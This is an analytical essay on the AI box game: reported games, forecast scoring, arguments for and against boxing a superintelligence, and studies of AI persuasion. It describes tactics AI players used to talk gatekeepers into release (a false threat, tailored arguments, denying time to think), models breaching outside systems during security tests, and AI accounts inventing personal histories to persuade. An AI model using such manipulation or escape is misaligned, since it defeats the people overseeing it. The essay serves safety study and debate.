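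A later AI player used the Tuxedage ruleset, with no money at stake, to try the kind of win its critics had complained about. The player falsely warned the gatekeeper, DaemonicSigil, that a program was about to send hours of disgusting text, which the rules would oblige him to read, and that only releasing the AI would stop it. DaemonicSigil answered "Acknowledged", and the AI player, who had little else prepared, eventually conceded. That answer seems hard to distinguish from "k", so the ban on such replies may be difficult to enforce. DaemonicSigil guessed that the bluff would have beaten 15 percent of LessWrong users. Readers objected that a real gatekeeper would look away and have the AI shut down. The player agreed that the plan went against the spirit of the game, but no rule forbade it.

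The most discussed recent loss by a gatekeeper came in a 2024 game under the Yudkowsky rules, with small changes, rather than Tuxedage's. The gatekeeper was datawitch, who wrote *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, and a housemate called Ra played the AI. They used the chat service Discord from separate rooms, staked no money and did not announce the game on LessWrong beforehand. datawitch could not imagine losing to anyone of roughly equal ability, and had noted that the rules allowed a stubborn refusal to listen. datawitch released the AI after about four hours, so an AI player can evidently win without a rule that forces the gatekeeper to consider every argument. Like Tarwedge, datawitch played against someone who knew them well, which Tuxedage had warned gatekeepers never to do.

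Several readers of datawitch's account were unconvinced. One offered to play gatekeeper at ten to one, staking between $10,000 and $100,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. Another had won as gatekeeper, as expected, but never reported it, and wondered how many others had done the same. A third recalled easily beating a friend in about 2015. Easy wins for the gatekeeper make dull posts, so the published games probably overstate how often the AI gets out.

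## What the games show about boxing an AI

### Five games and three forecasts

Tuxedage won two of five games as the AI, or three of six if the game against DEA7TH was a separate one. Either way, there are too few games to estimate with much precision how often a player like Tuxedage would win. The exact 95 percent confidence interval (the range of underlying win rates that the result doesn't rule out by the usual statistical standard) runs from about 5 to 85 percent for two wins in five, and from about 12 to 88 percent for three in six. A player with only a one in five chance of winning each game would still win at least two out of five about a quarter of the time.

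Even these intervals imply too much precision, because they treat the games as repeated trials of the same task. Tuxedage changed the rules after January and then let Alexei decide the facts of the story. By the first anonymous game, Tuxedage had published enough about the method for the gatekeeper to prepare for it. Some of these changes helped the AI player and others hurt. If the reports are honest, they show that Tuxedage could sometimes win, but they can't support a precise estimate of how often.

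For three of the games, both players recorded how likely they thought the AI was to win. Tuxedage also asked the gatekeepers, before and after play, how likely an Oracle AI would be to beat them.

| Gatekeeper | Tuxedage's forecast of an AI win | Gatekeeper's forecast of an AI win | Result | Gatekeeper's chance of losing to an Oracle AI, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoundLogic | 95% | 1%, later 10% | AI win | 30%, then 99–100% |
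| Alexei | 90% | 2% | Gatekeeper win | 99%, then over 99.9% |
| First anonymous gatekeeper | 85% | Under 1% | Gatekeeper win | 50%, then over 80% |

A standard way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an AI win as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25. Tuxedage's average over the three games is about 0.51, roughly twice that. Including the forecast for Alexei is a little unfair because it came before the two players changed the rules, but without it the average is still 0.36.

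The gatekeepers average about 0.33, or 0.27 using SoundLogic's revised figure, so they also did worse than someone who always said 50 percent. Nearly all of the penalty comes from SoundLogic, since the other two correctly predicted that they would win. But Alexei did not think his win vindicated his forecast. He had believed he couldn't lose because he couldn't imagine an argument that would persuade him, which is the mistake Yudkowsky designed the game to expose. After winning, Alexei called this "a terrible method" of estimating the chance.

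The Oracle AI estimates all rose, though Alexei's was already close to 100 percent. SoundLogic's changed much more. Before the game he thought he would probably hold out against such a machine, and afterwards he was almost certain that he wouldn't. He also raised his estimate that people would build human-level AI this century from 40 to 60 percent, because the game had taught him how people work and how Yudkowsky thinks. Two hours of role-play is weak evidence about whether people will build human-level AI, so this change suggests that he was revising his opinions rather freely that evening.

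Tuxedage was unsure that the games had changed anything, since these gatekeepers, unlike Yudkowsky's, had already believed that they could lose to an AI. Tuxedage also had doubts about luck and rationalization. Rationalization might well explain the gatekeepers' praise. It might also explain why all three gave Tuxedage an 80 or 90 percent chance of beating an average person, which is far above the success rate against actual opponents. It is a poor explanation for why SoundLogic released the AI, since he did so before the praise and it cost him $40.

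Luck is harder to rule out. Alexei was convinced that Tuxedage had beaten SoundLogic through skill, because the other AI players he knew of had been insincere or hadn't tried very hard. Alexei had played against Tuxedage himself, so his opinion is some evidence, but it comes from only one opponent.

### Money and curiosity

Carl Shulman, who released Yudkowsky's AI despite a large stake, had played to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought that Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone who had a real motive outside the game to win, whether money or status, and that winning against Shulman had made Yudkowsky overconfident about the next two challengers.

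Tuxedage's results fit this theory. SoundLogic let the AI out when it cost him $40, and the two gatekeepers with $750 at stake did not. Across Yudkowsky's and Tuxedage's games, excluding those with unknown stakes, the AI player won three of the four games with little or no money involved and one of the five with a lot. The four include MixedNuts's game, for which nobody reported a stake. If money made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in that direction would still occur about one time in six. The theory is plausible, but nine games are too few to establish it.

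If Shulman is right, the games look like weak evidence about real boxes, because a person guarding a dangerous AI would have far more at stake than $750. Shulman accepted that the difference was serious but called it "something of a two-edged sword", since a real gatekeeper would also have real reasons to release the AI. Another LessWrong poster concluded that games with no money at stake are the most realistic, as long as the gatekeeper can pretend to be in the scenario. A bet gives the gatekeeper a reason only to refuse, even when release would be best for everyone in the story.

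Someone else in the discussion objected that a gatekeeper in the story has no reason to believe the AI's promises or threats. This is a good reason for suspicion, but a real AI could build a record of useful and accurate answers before the question of release arose. A human player can only declare that such a record exists. So the games probably understate both the temptation to release an AI and the fear of doing so, and it's unclear which understatement matters more.

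The players were also unusual people. Alexei, like SoundLogic, was curious. He wanted to find out whether he was underrating persuasion or overrating other people's defences. The first anonymous gatekeeper wanted to confirm that the game was trivial to win. Tuxedage had assumed that gatekeepers cared more about learning something than about winning, and this was roughly true until the anonymous gatekeeper played. A curious gatekeeper keeps reading to see what comes next, which is what the AI player needs.

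A laboratory may struggle to find less curious guards, because people who build an AI to ask it questions presumably want to hear the answers. The anonymous gatekeeper thought that the skills needed to beat Tuxedage had little to do with most forms of intelligence, and that volunteers who play to prove they can't be outsmarted are thinking about the game in the wrong way. If so, the cleverest researcher may be a bad choice of gatekeeper.

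### The argument for pessimism

The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. A human AI player can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper who intends to refuse.
2. A superintelligence would be more persuasive than any human.
3. Talking one's way out of a real box would be no harder than winning the game.
4. When the prisoner is a superintelligence, even a small chance of release is too high.

The games bear directly only on the claim about human players, and they support it fairly well. One defender of the game on LessWrong called it an existence proof. It counters the claim that no amount of social skill could get an AI out of a box, whether Tuxedage's true win rate is 10 percent or 80 percent.

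Critics replied that the game might not be about boxing. One asked what it tested besides two humans' ability to outwit each other under arbitrary rules. Another imagined an experiment that decides the AI's release by coin toss, and pointed out that you could reject it as evidence without having any opinion on how hard boxing is. The comparison is unfair because someone in the game has to change a person's mind. But the critic is right that a design flaw counts against the game whatever one thinks of boxing.

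The premise about small chances came up in an argument between Shulman and another poster, who reasoned that an AI has to defeat only the weakest part of its confinement. If it has a 1 percent chance of talking a human into switching off the other safeguards, the box can be at most 99 percent safe, however good those safeguards are.

Shulman replied that other measures could make an escape attempt less likely. A prisoner with a 1 percent chance of escape, who faces execution for a failed attempt, might stay put. Designers might likewise build an AI that doesn't gamble on long odds, then punish failed attempts or reward it for not trying. The other poster answered that this only replaces one minimum risk with another. He or she added that prisoners do try when their situation is bad enough, as people have done in North Korean camps. They don't have to enjoy risk to try, because a 1 percent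 chance can be their best option. Shulman suggested making the alternative to escaping "fairly good".

Shulman's arithmetic is right. If the AI has a one in ten chance of making an attempt, and an attempt has a one in a hundred chance of succeeding, the risk is one in a thousand. But his remedy requires designers to shape what the AI wants, or at least how it weighs risks, and people propose boxes largely because they don't trust themselves to do that.

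The 1 percent figure also needs a unit, such as per conversation. If each conversation has a 1 percent chance of ending in release, and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one release over a hundred conversations is 63 percent. This argument seems to me stronger than the poster's own, but it depends on a per-conversation probability that we can't estimate from the games.

Shulman still supported boxing after losing the game. He thought it would work better on systems only modestly more intelligent than people, and that it was cheap and might help with stronger ones. He said that nearly everyone he had asked at MIRI and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute agreed. The 1 percent argument is an argument against relying on a human gatekeeper alone. It doesn't contradict Shulman's position, because a cheap safeguard is still worth having even if it fails one time in a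 hundred.

### Where a real box would differ

Some features of Tuxedage's games made the AI player's task easier than a real AI's would be. Tuxedage researched SoundLogic before they played, and one reader thought this violated the spirit of the game, because a boxed AI would know only what the researcher revealed over the terminal. Another replied that the AI and the researcher might have talked about all sorts of things before the AI tried to escape. That is a fair point about an AI that people consult regularly. One precaution would be to rotate the staff and keep their names from the AI. The first reader similarly wanted the game's players to stay anonymous to each other.

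The game also has only one gatekeeper, who decides alone and on the spot. A laboratory could require several people to agree and make them wait a week. If two people each had an independent 1 percent chance of giving in, the chance that both would is one in ten thousand. The real chance would be higher, because an argument that works on one colleague may work on the other, and the first one persuaded could help persuade the second. But Tuxedage's method depended on tailoring arguments to one person and giving him no time to think, and a committee with a required delay would make both much harder.

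The game also differs from real boxing in how gatekeepers can prepare. One critic of the game expected real gatekeepers to train on transcripts of earlier attempts, which players can't do because the logs are secret. The first anonymous gatekeeper, who had Tuxedage's reports to prepare from, came closest to this.

Other differences make the game harder for the AI player. datawitch, who lost as gatekeeper in 2024, pointed out that a game's gatekeeper has to hold out for only two hours, while a real one would have to do so indefinitely as a full-time job. The AI player also isn't superintelligent, and can win only if the gatekeeper chooses to release the AI. datawitch thought the fact that AI players win at all was at least weak evidence that a superintelligence could too, but didn't claim that these handicaps exactly cancel the lower stakes. This seems right, though the evidence is weak.

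Because the AI can win only if the gatekeeper releases it voluntarily, the games don't test any other way a box can fail. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they did not have to persuade anybody.

datawitch also noted that companies hardly try to box their AIs anyway, and that OpenAI and Google gave theirs internet access within months of launch. Another commenter compared the problem to fire safety. Builders put electrical junctions in boxes, divide large buildings into concrete compartments and leave gaps between buildings, because they assume that somebody will be careless. On this view a gatekeeper who gives in is one more spark to plan for. The difficulty, as the commenter admitted, is that an escaped AI doesn't glow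 or smoke, so it may not be obvious that anything has got out.

### Persuasion by actual AI systems

In 2013 the claim that a machine would be more persuasive than a person was a guess, but there is now direct evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the main design, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

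The strongest human opponents were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral did, and the AI systems moved people another 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders.

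The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since had extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were true.

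This result somewhat supports Tuxedage's idea of the game as logical speed chess. It also suggests that limiting how much the AI can write, and how fast, would be a simple way to improve a box. But the limit would make the AI less useful, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the slowed AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters. A superintelligence might also have advantages that don't depend on volume.

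However, the people in these experiments had no duty to resist. Shifting a stranger's opinion of a policy by 13 points is much easier than getting someone to do something they have promised not to do. The study's test of behaviour is only slightly closer to the game. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and professional fundraisers by about 7. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objected that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary giving. They seem even less likely to carry over to a decision about releasing a dangerous AI.

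The effects also faded. When the researchers recontacted people a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for elections but not for boxing an AI, because a gatekeeper only has to give in once for the AI to get out. SoundLogic also changed his mind after his game, but he had already released the AI.

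Outside the laboratory, AI persuasion has so far looked much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, while two other groups used an ordinary chatbot. People in one of those two groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The quiet campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points.

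Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, based on the American midterm elections. One campaign used chatbots to canvass by text message, and only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied.

Linch gives such real-world results more weight than the experiments, and rates current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined. But Linch also suspects that laboratory studies understate what the systems can do, because researchers mostly require them to be honest. In a covert experiment on a Reddit debating forum, AI accounts that invented personal histories, including one of being a rape victim, ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing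 people's minds. Tuxedage also used tactics that no ethics board would approve.

The finding that people ignore chatbots is less reassuring for boxing than for politics. A voter can delete a message unread, but a gatekeeper's job is to read what the AI writes, and the Tuxedage ruleset also requires the gatekeeper to reply. The laboratory conversations are therefore the better guide to a gatekeeper's situation, unless the box's designers let the gatekeeper stop reading and walk away.
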